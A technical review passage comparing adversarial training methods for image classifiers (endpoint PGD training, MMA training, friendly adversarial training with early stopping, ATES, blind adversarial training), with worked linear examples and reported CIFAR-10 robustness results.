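With two classes, the cross-entropy is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin function. Its slope with respect to m is −1/(1 + e^m). A training step on a point therefore changes the weights by the gradient of m with respect to the weights, multiplied by the learning rate and by the factor 1/(1 + e^m). For the earlier linear classifier, m(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, an eight-step attack from (3, 2) gives these values:

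| Point | Attack steps | m | Factor 1/(1 + e^m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input (3, 2) | 0 | 12 | 0.000006 |
| Last correct point (1.5, 0.5) | 3 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| First misclassified point (1, 0) | 4 | −2 | 0.88 |
| Endpoint (−1, −2) | 8 | −16 | Nearly 1 |

The clean input has almost no effect on training because its factor is about 143,000 times smaller than that of the first misclassified point. This is why a confident classifier learns much more from attacked inputs than from clean ones.

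But this doesn't justify preferring the crossing to the endpoint, because the endpoint's factor is about 14% higher. The factor, like m, also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling the scores would lower the factor at the last correct point from 0.18 to 0.05.

### One update on two different points

The direction of the weight change gives a better reason. A step of gradient descent at learning rate 0.1 on a training point z changes the linear classifier as follows, where s is the factor 1/(1 + e^m) at z:

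w → w + 0.1 · s · z and b → b + 0.1 · s

The clean input's L∞ margin starts at 12/7 = 1.714. Training on the first misclassified point, (1, 0), with s = 0.881, gives

- w = (3.088, 4) and b = −4.912
- m(3, 2) = 9.264 + 8 − 4.912 = 12.352
- L∞ margin = 12.352 / 7.088 = 1.743

Training on the endpoint, (−1, −2), with s almost exactly 1, gives

- w = (2.9, 3.8) and b = −4.9
- m(3, 2) = 8.7 + 7.6 − 4.9 = 11.4
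- L∞ margin = 11.4 / 6.7 = 1.701

The first update moves the boundary away from the clean input, and the second moves it closer. The second update still raises m at the endpoint, as intended, from −16 to −15.4.

This result depends on where the origin lies, because the change in w is proportional to z. Suppose we move the origin to the clean input, so that the first misclassified point is at (−2, −2) and the endpoint is at (−4, −4). The same classifier is now m = 3u₁ + 4u₂ + 12. Updating on the first misclassified point then gives a margin of 12.088 / 6.648 = 1.818, and updating on the endpoint gives 12.1 / 6.2 = 1.952. Both updates increase the margin, and the endpoint increases it more. So the example proves that training on an endpoint can shrink the margin, but not that it usually does.

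It also needs a budget far larger than the margin. The endpoint is at an L∞ distance of 4 from the clean input, about 2.3 times the margin. With a budget of 2, projection would hold the attack at (1, 0), and the first misclassified point would also be the endpoint.

Training on the crossing also has a weakness, because it may not improve m farther along the path. In the original coordinates, m at the endpoint is still exactly −16 after the update on (1, 0). Scores at neighbouring points in a deep network usually change together, but fitting points just past the boundary may still leave the network vulnerable to other perturbations within the budget, especially in directions the attack didn't take.

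### How fast the boundary moves

*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) derives a formula that also covers deep networks. The derivation treats training as continuous, with weights θ that change over time t. The boundary point nearest to an image x is x̂, and R is the L2 distance between them.

1. As the boundary moves, x̂ moves with it, so m(x̂, θ) stays at zero. Differentiating gives ∇ₓm · dx̂/dt + ∇_θm · dθ/dt = 0.
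2. Only movement along the line from x to x̂ changes the distance. If u is the unit vector in that direction, dR/dt = u · dx̂/dt.
3. At the nearest point this line meets the boundary at a right angle, and ∇ₓm points back towards the correct class. Therefore u = −∇ₓm / ‖∇ₓm‖₂.
4. Putting these together gives

dR/dt = (∇_θm · dθ/dt) / ‖∇ₓm‖₂

with every gradient taken at x̂. The numerator is the rate at which training raises m at the boundary point. The same rise moves the boundary farther where m is flatter, hence the denominator. For an L∞ margin, the sum of the absolute entries of ∇ₓm replaces its L2 length. The formula also works for a boundary point that is only locally the nearest, which is what an attack normally finds. It fails at moments when the nearest point jumps to another part of the boundary.

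If the training step uses the logistic loss at a point z, then dθ/dt is proportional to s · ∇_θm(z), and the formula becomes

dR/dt ∝ s · ∇_θm(x̂) · ∇_θm(z) / ‖∇ₓm(x̂)‖₂

When z is x̂ itself, the product of the two gradients is a squared length, so it can't be negative. A small enough training step on the nearest boundary point then increases the margin, unless the gradient there is zero. For any other z, the sign of the product depends on whether the weight changes that raise m at z also raise it at x̂.

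In the linear example, the product is x̂ · z + 1, and the nearest point in L2 is (1.56, 0.08). For the first misclassified point, the product is 2.56, and the formula predicts that the L2 margin will rise by 0.045. The actual rise is 0.044. For the endpoint, the product is −0.72, and the formula predicts that the margin will fall by 0.014. The actual fall is 0.015.

This is the best theoretical argument for training near the boundary, and Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) had already reached its main conclusion in *MMA Training*. They proved that lowering the loss at the nearest boundary point increases the margin, including for ReLU networks under some conditions. They also showed that endpoint training, which lowers the highest loss within the budget, instead pushes one level of m outward. If the budget is smaller than the margin, that level lies between the image and the boundary, so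 its distance from the image is a lower bound on the margin. If the budget is larger, the level lies beyond the boundary and its distance is only an upper bound, so an update can push the level outward while the boundary moves closer to the image.

However, the guarantee applies to the nearest boundary point, and an attack path usually crosses the boundary somewhere else, so the first misclassified step of PGD is a rough substitute for x̂.

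There is also a good theoretical reason to train on the endpoint. A robust model must be right at every input within the budget, so the worst one matters most. If the attack finds the highest loss, the gradient there is also the gradient of the worst-case loss (Danskin's theorem), and a small training step lowers that loss. Training on the crossing doesn't guarantee this. But an image counts as robust only when its margin exceeds the budget, so reducing its worst-case loss from very high to high doesn't make it robust.

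#### Measurements during training

To test whether endpoint training moves the decision boundary the wrong way, Xu, Sun and colleagues measured the boundary's speed in two partly trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. One had 85% clean accuracy and no robustness, and the other had 75% clean accuracy and 42% accuracy under PGD-20. They updated each network once with ordinary adversarial training at 8/255, using ten-step PGD, and located the nearest boundary points with 100 iterations of FAB.

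Among correctly classified images with margins below 8/255, the boundary moved towards 28.8% in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though the update had used those images. This made them easier to attack. The boundary moved away from most of the vulnerable images, so endpoint training was working on average.

The experiment used a small sample, one batch per network, and doesn't separate two possible causes. An image's own endpoint may move the boundary the wrong way, as in the linear example, or the other images in the batch may outweigh the endpoint's effect. Updating on one image at a time would distinguish these causes. DyART, a method that trains on near-boundary points and gives small margins more influence, roughly halved the share on the first network, but it changes both the points and their influence, so this result doesn't show which change caused the reduction.

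Ding and colleagues proposed max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, which approximates the nearest boundary point for each correctly classified image and trains on that point until the image's margin reaches a set maximum. They compared it with PGD training on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 2.5, using 1,000-step DDN to estimate the margins of 500 training images after every epoch. At the end of training, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05 with PGD training, compared with 20.4% with MMA training. PGD training had also pushed some margins past 2.5, so it widened the margins of easy images without widening those of many hard ones.

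This fits the theory, though 2.5 is a large budget, five times what Croce and colleagues used in their CIFAR-10 tests. Ding and colleagues also define the margin of a misclassified image as zero, so some of the gap may come from images that the PGD-trained network never learned to classify, rather than from correctly classified images close to the boundary.

*Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows this movement in a toy experiment. Liu and colleagues used five-step PGD to train a network with one hidden layer to separate two noisy rings of points. Robust accuracy swung between epochs. It dropped suddenly at epoch 27, when the boundary shifted so far during the epoch that points of one class ended up on the wrong side. Liu and colleagues fixed this by blending the weights of successive epochs, while still training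 on endpoints. They had set a high learning rate, 0.5, to reproduce the unstable training they saw on image datasets. At least some of the damage therefore comes from the size of the updates rather than the choice of training points.

### Cross-over mixture

The arguments so far treat each image separately. Zhang and colleagues consider how attacked points from different classes can mix with each other's examples, a problem they call cross-over mixture. They illustrate it with two groups of points in a plane, separated by a boundary. As PGD continues, the attacked points of each class cross the boundary and end up among the clean points of the other class. Training must then assign different labels to points that are almost in the same place. Fitting both would require a very convoluted boundary, and the attempt can ruin accuracy on clean inputs. If the attack stops just after the crossing,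 the attacked points remain near the boundary, and a modest bend in it can fit them.

An image with 3,072 pixel values is very different from a point in a plane. Changing a picture of a bird by 8/255 leaves it looking like a bird and far from any picture of a deer in pixel space. Zhang and colleagues accept that the mixture may not appear in the inputs, and look for it in the outputs of the network's later layers.

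They trained an eight-layer network on clean CIFAR-10 pictures of birds and deer, then attacked it with PGD-20 at a budget of about 8/255. They plotted the outputs of the last three layers in two dimensions, once with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and once with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbours together. The two classes formed separate clusters for clean pictures and overlapped heavily at the PGD endpoints. When the attack stopped at the first wrong prediction, the classes overlapped much less. Plots of deer, horses and trucks looked similar for a larger network trained on all ten classes.

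These plots are weak evidence that mixture makes training harder. The networks had been trained only on clean images, so they had little or no robustness, and PGD could raise the wrong class's score far above the correct one's. The final layer outputs the scores and the layers just before it determine them, so a successful attack must make these layers' outputs resemble another class's. The plots confirm that PGD goes well past the boundary, which the margin function along the path would also show. They don't show that a network in training can't learn to separate the classes again. Ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 does this for about half of all test images.

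Failures at larger budgets support the idea better. When Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 endpoints, robust accuracy dropped sharply once the training budget exceeded about 0.06 (15/255). They attribute the drop to the mixture, but Ding and colleagues' theory also predicts problems at large budgets, because more images then have margins smaller than the budget.

### Points that get harder as the model improves

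Curriculum learning means giving a model easy examples first and harder ones later. Training on points near the boundary does this automatically. Early on, the boundary is close to the images, so the attack stops after a step or two. As the model becomes more robust, the boundary moves farther from the images and the training points become more strongly perturbed. Earlier curricula required a schedule for the number of PGD steps or for how thoroughly the attack had to converge.

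Zhang and colleagues checked this by counting the attack steps per image in friendly adversarial training, their early-stopping method. The average rose gradually over 100 epochs, with small jumps at epochs 60 and 90, when they cut the learning rate by a factor of ten. The rise confirms that the examples get harder, but not that the order helped. Steps to failure should also rise during successful endpoint training, which makes the model more robust too.

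Ding and colleagues ran a more direct test, although they trained on PGD endpoints rather than crossing points. They changed only the budget, which was either fixed or grew steadily from zero to its full value over the first 50 epochs. The table gives CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy measured under a combination of repeated PGD attacks and attacks transferred from other models.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
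|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255, fixed | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| 8/255, growing | 85.63% | 46.19% | 12.22% |
| 16/255, fixed | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% |
| 16/255, growing | 70.68% | 47.00% | 21.72% |
| 24/255, fixed | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% |
| 24/255, growing | 58.36% | 41.13% | 23.76% |

Training with a fixed budget of 24/255 produced a network no better than guessing among ten classes, and increasing the budget gradually prevented this failure. At 8/255, the standard budget for CIFAR-10, the gradual increase made almost no difference. So a gradual start matters when the full budget is too large for an untrained network to learn from, and 8/255 doesn't seem to be that large.

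The rescue also limits the case for cross-over mixture. After epoch 50, the rescued network trained on endpoints at the full 24/255, as the failed one had. If mixed endpoints were impossible to fit at that budget, training should have broken down then, so the difficulty seems to lie mainly in starting with them. A schedule shared by every image was enough to overcome it, but unlike stopping at each crossing, such a schedule can't give harder points to robust images and easier ones to vulnerable images.

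### Points with doubtful labels

Adversarial training keeps an image's original label after an attack. This label is usually one-hot, meaning the correct class has a probability of 1 and all others 0. If the attack changes a handwritten 4 until it looks like a 9, the label is wrong, and training on it teaches the model a mistake. The endpoint of the attack's trajectory is the riskiest image to train on because it is usually the most heavily changed.

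Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found signs of this when they fine-tuned networks on DeepFool examples, which lie just past the boundary. One extra epoch on these examples made the networks significantly more robust. Fine-tuning on the same perturbations multiplied by two and by three, which changed only the distance, made the network less robust. They suggest that the longer perturbations may actually turn one MNIST digit into another. But lengthening a DeepFool perturbation in a straight line isn't the same as continuing a PGD path, and the experiment had no fixed limit on perturbation size to keep the digits recognizable.

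Points near the crossing can also have doubtful labels. A picture halfway between a 4 and a 9 should have a label split between the two classes, because a one-hot label would be too certain. But the label is doubtful only if the picture is ambiguous to people. Croce and colleagues found many images that clearly showed one class even though a network gave two classes equal probability. Within a budget of 8/255, almost every point on the path still looks like the original picture, so the original label is right at both the crossing and the endpoint. Label errors are therefore a reason to avoid distant endpoints when the budget is large, but a much weaker reason at the usual CIFAR-10 setting.

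### Teaching a second network with boundary points

One way around the label problem is to take the label from another network. Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018) did this in *Knowledge Distillation with Adversarial Samples Supporting Decision Boundary* to improve distillation from a large teacher network to a small student. They attack the teacher to find points just past its boundary, then train the student to reproduce the teacher's probabilities there. Near the boundary these are typically split between two classes, so the student learns where the teacher's boundary lies, whereas a one-hot label would train it to move the boundary.

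The search starts from an image that both networks classify correctly and moves it toward a chosen target class. Each step follows the gradient of the difference between the original class's score and the target's. The step length is proportional to that difference plus a small constant, so the steps shrink near the boundary but don't stop short of it. The search ends at the first point where the target class scores higher than the original. It discards the attempt if a third class scores highest or if it doesn't reach such a point within ten steps.

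Heo and colleagues compared several kinds of extra training points, averaging each result over ten runs. The teacher was a ResNet-26 with 92.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the student was a ResNet-8, which reached 86.02% without a teacher.

| Extra points for the student | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, ordinary distillation | 86.66% |
| Images with random noise | 86.73% |
| DeepFool examples | 86.95% |
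| FGSM examples | 87.06% |
| Boundary points, target class picked at random | 87.08% |
| Boundary points, target class picked by the teacher's probabilities | 87.32% |

The full method gained 0.66 points over ordinary distillation, while random noise gained only 0.07. Heo and colleagues conclude that boundary points suit distillation better than other adversarial examples do. However, most of the boundary points' advantage came from targeting the classes that the teacher distinguished least well from the correct one. With random target classes, they did about as well as FGSM examples, which are not designed to stay near the boundary. DeepFool examples, which also lie just past the boundary, did slightly worse than FGSM. The differences between these kinds of adversarial examples are small, and the paper does not report how much the ten runs varied.

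Boundary points transferred information about the teacher's boundary to the student. Heo and colleagues attacked both networks from the same test images and compared the perturbations that reached each boundary. Ordinary distillation mostly made the perturbations more similar in length, whereas adding boundary points also made them more similar in direction. The benefit over training without a teacher was larger with less training data. However, the method worked best when the influence of the boundary points fell to zero three quarters of the way through training, and keeping them to the end reduced accuracy. Heo and colleagues measured only clean accuracy, not robustness.

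### Boundary points against endpoints in robust accuracy

MMA training is a more relevant test because it uses one-hot labels and is designed to improve robustness. Ding et al. and Xu, Sun et al. both compared it with PGD endpoint training at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Evaluation | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust at 4/255 | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, PGD and transferred attacks | Endpoints | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
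| Ding and colleagues, PGD and transferred attacks | MMA | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 18.91% |
| Xu, Sun and colleagues, AutoAttack | Endpoints | 85.65% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
| Xu, Sun and colleagues, AutoAttack | MMA | 83.22% | 64.42% | 44.02% | 13.78% |

In the original evaluation, MMA training was somewhat less robust at small budgets but clearly more robust at 16/255. In the later evaluation, it was less robust at every budget, by more than nine points at 8/255. The later evaluation's stronger test, AutoAttack, may explain part of the change. That evaluation also used weight averaging and stopped training early to avoid robust overfitting. These techniques probably helped endpoint training more than they helped MMA.

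MMA training differs from ordinary adversarial training in more than where it places training points. It uses the clean version of any image that the model gets wrong, adds a clean loss for the rest, and can keep enlarging margins that already exceed 8/255. Ding and colleagues added the clean loss because training without it flattened the loss around each image so much that PGD became less efficient at finding boundary points. Poor boundary points would undermine the method, since its guarantee holds only at the nearest boundary point. Even with these differences, a large deficit under AutoAttack is strong evidence that placing training points close to the boundary isn't enough by itself to improve robustness over ordinary adversarial training.

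## Stopping the attack where the prediction changes

Unlike MMA training, friendly adversarial training (FAT), the early-stopping method of Zhang and colleagues, doesn't have to search for a nearby boundary point for each image. The idea of stopping the attack early is slightly older than FAT. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) traces it to the runner-up in the defence track of a 2018 competition.

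### The objective and the algorithm

Instead of the highest loss within the budget, FAT's objective looks for the lowest loss among the points that the model misclassifies with some confidence:

minimise ℓ(f(x̃), y) over ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε, subject to ℓ(f(x̃), y) − min ℓ(f(x̃), j) ≥ ρ

The inner minimum runs over all classes j, and ρ is the confidence gap. With cross-entropy, the difference between two classes' losses at the same input equals the difference between their scores, so the condition is m(x̃) ≤ −ρ. With two classes, the loss depends only on m, and every point in the budget with m = −ρ satisfies the objective equally well. The objective therefore sets how wrong the prediction should be but, unlike MMA training, doesn't favor the nearest such point.

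Zhang and colleagues approximate this objective with an algorithm called PGD-K-τ, where K is the maximum number of steps and τ is the number of extra steps after the crossing:

1. Start at the clean image and check the prediction.
2. If the prediction is wrong and τ is zero, stop and train on the current point. If it is wrong and τ is above zero, reduce τ by one.
3. Take one PGD step, project back into the budget and check again, up to K steps in total.

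In the earlier linear example, with a maximum of eight steps of 0.5 from (3, 2), the choice of τ gives these training points:

| τ | Training point | Margin function | Attack gradients computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | −2 | 4 |
| 1 | (0.5, −0.5) | −5.5 | 5 |
| 2 | (0, −1) | −9 | 6 |
| 3 | (−0.5, −1.5) | −12.5 | 7 |
| 4 or more | (−1, −2), the endpoint | −16 | 8 |

Zhang and colleagues describe τ times the step size α as an approximation to ρ. But τα is a distance in pixel values, while ρ is a difference in scores. Here one extra step adds 0.5 to the distance and 3.5 to the confidence gap, and the gap would grow more in a network with steeper scores. The same τ can therefore produce a low-confidence error on one image and a very confident error on another.

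If the path never crosses the boundary, the algorithm returns the endpoint, so FAT treats robust images exactly as ordinary adversarial training does. If the model already misclassifies the clean image and τ is zero, the attack takes no steps and training uses the clean image. An untrained network gets most images wrong, so with τ at zero, FAT begins much like ordinary training on clean data.

### What the risk bound proves

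Zhang and colleagues justify FAT with a bound on the adversarial risk R, the share of inputs that have at least one misclassified point within the budget:

R ≤ E[ℓ(f(x), y)] + E[ℓ*(x, y)]

If an input has misclassified points within the perturbation budget, ℓ* is the lowest loss among those points, plus ρ. Otherwise, ℓ* is the highest loss anywhere in the budget. The loss must be at least 1 on every misclassified point, which is true of cross-entropy divided by ln 2.

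The bound follows almost directly from these definitions. Each vulnerable input adds 1 to the count behind R and at least 1 to the second term's total, so the second term alone is an upper bound. The bound is tighter than one that uses the highest loss for every input, because an input's lowest loss can't exceed its highest.

The theorem holds for any fixed classifier, but it doesn't prove that training on early-stopped points lowers the worst-case loss, or even this bound. With two classes, a model may classify a clean image correctly but misclassify some points within the budget around it. The lowest loss among those misclassified points is essentially the loss on the boundary, which is always ln 2, or 1 after scaling. The image therefore contributes 1 + ρ to the bound, however high the loss is beyond the boundary. A small change to the weights usually leaves that contribution unchanged,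 so the bound doesn't indicate how to adjust them.

FAT instead holds the selected point fixed and lowers the loss there. Danskin's theorem directly links endpoint training to its objective, but FAT has no equivalent link. The argument about how fast the boundary moves supports FAT better, but it strictly applies only to the nearest boundary point. The bound also assumes that the search finds a misclassified point whenever one exists, which PGD can't guarantee.

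### Accuracy under PGD

In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, each attack took at most ten steps of size 0.007 (about 1.8/255), and Zhang and colleagues increased τ during training. For plain FAT, τ began at 0 and rose to 1 at epoch 50 and to 2 at epoch 90, out of 120 epochs. The published results therefore come from a mixture of stopping rules, of which only τ = 0 stops the attack at the crossing.

They also applied early stopping to TRADES and to MART, a related method that puts more weight on clean images that the model misclassifies. The last column below shows accuracy under a 30-step PGD attack that uses the margin function as its loss, which the paper labels a Carlini and Wagner attack. Test attacks had a budget of about 8/255.

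| Training, with budget for FAT | WideResNet | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | PGD on the margin function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 32-10 | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| DAT | 32-10 | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |
| FAT, 8/255 | 32-10 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| FAT, 16/255 | 32-10 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |
| TRADES | 34-10 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 54.47% |
| FAT for TRADES, 8/255 | 34-10 | 86.60% | 55.98% | 54.29% |
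| FAT for TRADES, 16/255 | 34-10 | 84.39% | 57.12% | 54.36% |
| MART | 34-10 | 83.62% | 58.24% | 53.67% |
| FAT for MART, 8/255 | 34-10 | 86.40% | 57.89% | 52.28% |
| FAT for MART, 16/255 | 34-10 | 84.39% | 59.13% | 52.85% |

At 8/255, early stopping raised clean accuracy by 1.7 to 2.8 points and changed PGD-20 accuracy by less than one point. These results are the paper's evidence for its claim that robustness doesn't have to reduce clean accuracy. One reason for caution is that early stopping reduced MART's accuracy under the margin-function attack by 1.4 points. Another is that DAT, which stops each attack at a set level of convergence, was more robust under PGD than FAT at the same budget.

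The comparison with standard adversarial training is weak. Zhang and colleagues took the figures for standard training and DAT from the paper that introduced DAT, but trained the FAT networks themselves and reported the median of five runs at the last epoch. They followed the same test procedure, but the training may not have been comparable. Pang and colleagues compared the settings of more than twenty methods and found wide differences in learning rates, training lengths and weight decay. A slightly different weight decay alone could reduce robust accuracy by more than seven points, far more than any effect of FAT in the table.

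The borrowed baseline of 45.80% was also low. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that ordinary PGD training does about as well as TRADES if one keeps the best checkpoint instead of the last. TRADES had 56.6% robust accuracy at 8/255, so PGD training could do roughly ten points better than the baseline. Their early stopping ends training before robust overfitting sets in, whereas FAT stops the attack on each image early. They note that choosing the checkpoint on test data, as they did in this comparison, makes the result somewhat optimistic.

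The TRADES comparison is more closely matched, since Zhang and colleagues used the same network and penalty strength and retested the released TRADES model. With random starts, the released model scored 57.18% under PGD-20, compared with 56.65% for FAT for TRADES at 8/255. But the formula for FAT for TRADES applies the classification loss to clean images, as TRADES does, while its pseudocode applies the loss to attacked ones. The choice of images could itself affect the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

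### Extra steps after the crossing

To isolate the effect of τ, Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network and a ResNet-18 with every value from 0 to 10, five times each. Clean accuracy fell steadily as τ increased. Robust accuracy rose at first, then levelled off at around τ = 2. They therefore recommend values from 0 to 3.

The step size helps explain the plateau. Three extra steps of 0.007 cover 0.021, two thirds of the 8/255 budget. If an image is first misclassified at the second step, the attack ends after five steps, enough to move a pixel value all the way to its limit. At τ = 3, many training points must therefore already be close to the endpoint, and a larger τ can't make them much stronger. The useful range of τ would change with the step size.

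Stopping early also reduces the number of gradients computed. Ordinary ten-step training computes ten attack gradients per image, while FAT averaged fewer on all three networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, and fewest at τ = 0. The saving shrinks as the model becomes robust, because images that stay correctly classified still need every step. Suppose 60% of training images are still correctly classified after ten steps and the rest are misclassified after three on average. At τ = 0 the attack then needs 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2 gradients per image. Adding one backward pass for the weight update gives 8.2 instead of 11, a saving of about a quarter. To get this saving, the program must remove finished images from the batch, or the processor will keep computing steps that training doesn't use.

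### Larger budgets

FAT's advantage is clearer when the training budget is large. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at budgets from 0.03 to 0.15, about 8/255 to 38/255, using ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. FAT kept higher clean accuracy than standard training, and the gap widened as the budget grew. Above about 0.06, where standard training broke down, FAT's accuracy under PGD remained high. On SVHN, a dataset of street-view house numbers, standard training broke down at about half that budget and FAT again did not.

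This fits Ding and colleagues' finding that a full-strength attack at a large budget can ruin training from the start. FAT protects against this, but less so if τ is too large. At τ = 3, robust accuracy fell once the CIFAR-10 budget passed 0.09. The step size in these experiments grows with the budget, so beyond that point three extra steps cover at least 0.027, almost all of the usual test budget of 8/255 (about 0.031).

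However, PGD accuracy overestimates robustness at large training budgets. When the budget exceeded about 0.075, PGD accuracy kept rising but accuracy under the margin-function attack fell, with both standard training and FAT. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two losses lead the attacks in different directions, and that a network trained on PGD examples learns to resist only the PGD attack. An attacker can use either loss, so the lower accuracy is the relevant one.

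### FAT under AutoAttack

Zhang and colleagues didn't report AutoAttack results. The early-stopped WideResNet-34-10 in the earlier AutoAttack results scored 53.51%, with 84.52% clean accuracy. Its clean accuracy suggests it is a version of FAT for TRADES trained at 16/255. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, Yang, Kong and Kim (2023) later reran ordinary training methods on the same architecture, three times each. Standard PGD training reached 87.02% clean accuracy and 53.98% under AutoAttack, better on both measures than the early-stopped network. TRADES reached 85.86% and 54.31%.

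Those networks had different training settings, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of early stopping. Pang and colleagues tested this more directly by training ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and changing only the attack's stopping rule, raising τ by one at two epochs. For every version, they kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD.

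| Stopping rule | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ten steps | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Early stopping, τ raised at epochs 40 and 70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.6% |
| Early stopping, τ raised at epochs 40 and 100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |
| Early stopping, τ raised at epochs 60 and 100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% |

Early stopping raised clean accuracy by three to four points and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by about two to two and a half. Under PGD, the drop was less than half as large. PGD overestimated robustness relative to AutoAttack by 5.1 points for the ordinary network and by 6.1 to 7.2 points for the early-stopped networks.

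In the same experiments, Pang and colleagues also increased the budget gradually over the first 10 to 20 epochs, then trained at full strength. This changed clean accuracy by less than 0.3 points and AutoAttack accuracy by less than 0.4. At this budget, FAT's extra clean accuracy therefore more likely comes from using weaker examples throughout training than from using them only at the start.

So FAT can improve clean accuracy, but at 8/255 the gain comes with some loss of robustness. A user who values both may accept losing two points under AutoAttack to gain four points of clean accuracy. Ordinary PGD training with a slightly smaller budget makes a similar trade, and a comparison with it would show whether stopping at the crossing loses less robustness for the same gain in clean accuracy. Implementation details can have effects of similar size. In Pang and colleagues' tests on a WideResNet-34-10,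 changing how batch normalization (a layer that rescales the network's internal signals) behaved during the attack raised clean accuracy by 1.31 points and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.26.

FAT's own results do not support the broader claim that a network can be made robust without losing clean accuracy. Its best clean accuracy in the main table is 89.34%, while an undefended network of similar size reaches about 95%. FAT reduced only the additional loss of accuracy caused by one form of adversarial training.

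Results from another method, helper-based training (HAT), suggest that part of this loss is avoidable even under AutoAttack. HAT adds a training point twice as far from the clean image as the PGD endpoint and labels it with the prediction that a normally trained network makes at the endpoint. This discourages unnecessarily large margins. In Yang, Kong and Kim's comparison with TRADES, the method HAT extends, HAT raised clean accuracy from 85.86% to 86.98% and accuracy under AutoAttack slightly, from 54.31% to 54.63%.

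### Searching for each image's own budget

FAT can give each image a different perturbation, but never one larger than ε. MMA training replaces the shared budget with one for each image, which it updates throughout training. Ding and colleagues find the training point as follows:

1. Run PGD with the budget stored for that image.
2. Draw a straight line from the clean image through the result. If the attack succeeded, bisect between the two; if it failed, search farther along the line, up to a maximum length.
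3. Store the length found as the image's starting budget for the next time.

The search doesn't look for m = 0 directly, because the gradient of m jumps when a different wrong class takes the lead. It replaces the highest wrong score with a smooth combination of all the wrong scores, and stops where

f_y(x) = ln Σ exp(f_j(x)), summed over all classes j other than y

At this point the correct class has a probability of one half, which is the decision boundary when there are only two classes. With more classes, the correct class may still be the most probable, since the other half is split among several classes. MMA's training points can therefore lie slightly before the boundary, whereas FAT's successful attacks end past it.

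In Ding and colleagues' PGD-based tests, setting the maximum margin, d_max, to 12/255 gave 88.59% clean accuracy and 43.42% robust accuracy at 8/255. Raising d_max to 20/255 gave 86.56% clean accuracy and 46.89% robust accuracy, both slightly better than standard training. TRADES had higher robust accuracy at 8/255, 52.92%, but lower clean accuracy, 84.92%.

The choice of d_max matters less than the choice of ε in standard training. A fixed budget of 24/255 had ruined a network, but MMA training worked even with d_max at 32/255. If an image can't reach such a large margin, training keeps using points near its current boundary. This tolerance is useful when the defender doesn't know how strong an attack to expect. But MMA training runs a complete PGD attack on every correctly classified image and then a search, so it doesn't save computation as FAT does. Its more serious weakness is the deficit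 of about nine points under AutoAttack in the later comparison by Xu, Sun and colleagues.

### Stopping at a chosen difficulty

Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Progressive Hardening*, developed adversarial training with early stopping (ATES) independently of FAT. ATES adds a difficulty limit to the usual adversarial objective and stops the attack on an image when the attack reaches that limit. The limit rises during training, so the schedule controls the progression from easy to hard examples, whereas in FAT this progression depends on the model's own predictions.

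Sitawarin and colleagues report better clean and robust accuracy than standard adversarial training and TRADES. They also report stable training at large budgets, where ordinary training can produce a network that always predicts the same class. The stability is consistent with the results for FAT and for gradually increasing budgets. The claimed gain in robustness needs more support, since FAT also seemed to preserve robustness until AutoAttack revealed a loss. ATES also requires someone to choose how quickly the difficulty rises, and a schedule that suits one network may not suit another. *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training* (2024) describes SAT, a later method with Sitawarin as lead author, which applies a curriculum by smoothing the loss.

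### Stopping before the boundary

Xie, Xiang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Blind Adversarial Training* that training points should usually stop short of the boundary. Their method attacks each image with DeepFool and calculates the average L2 length of the perturbations. It shortens any longer perturbation to that average, then multiplies every perturbation by 0.9. For example, perturbations of length 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 become 0.45, 0.9 and 0.9. Training adds the loss on the perturbed images to the loss on the clean images.

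Training on points just past the boundary can weaken a good classifier, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose one class has an example at 1 and the other has one at −1, with m = wu for the class at 1. The best boundary is at u = 0, halfway between them. DeepFool with its usual 2% overshoot moves the first example to −0.02 and the second to 0.02. Training on these points alone lowers w, because each is on the other class's side, even though the boundary is already in the best place. If the perturbations are multiplied by 0.9, the points are at 0.082 and −0.082, and training raises w instead.

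In a related result, Xie and colleagues prove that, for a one-layer network and two points, training on unrestricted boundary attacks cannot reach the most robust boundary. This is consistent with the finding that training at an image's nearest boundary point increases that image's margin. That finding concerns a single image, whereas with these two points, any increase in one's margin reduces the other's. Limiting the perturbation to less than half the distance between the classes would avoid the problem, which is one reason FAT keeps its limit of ε.

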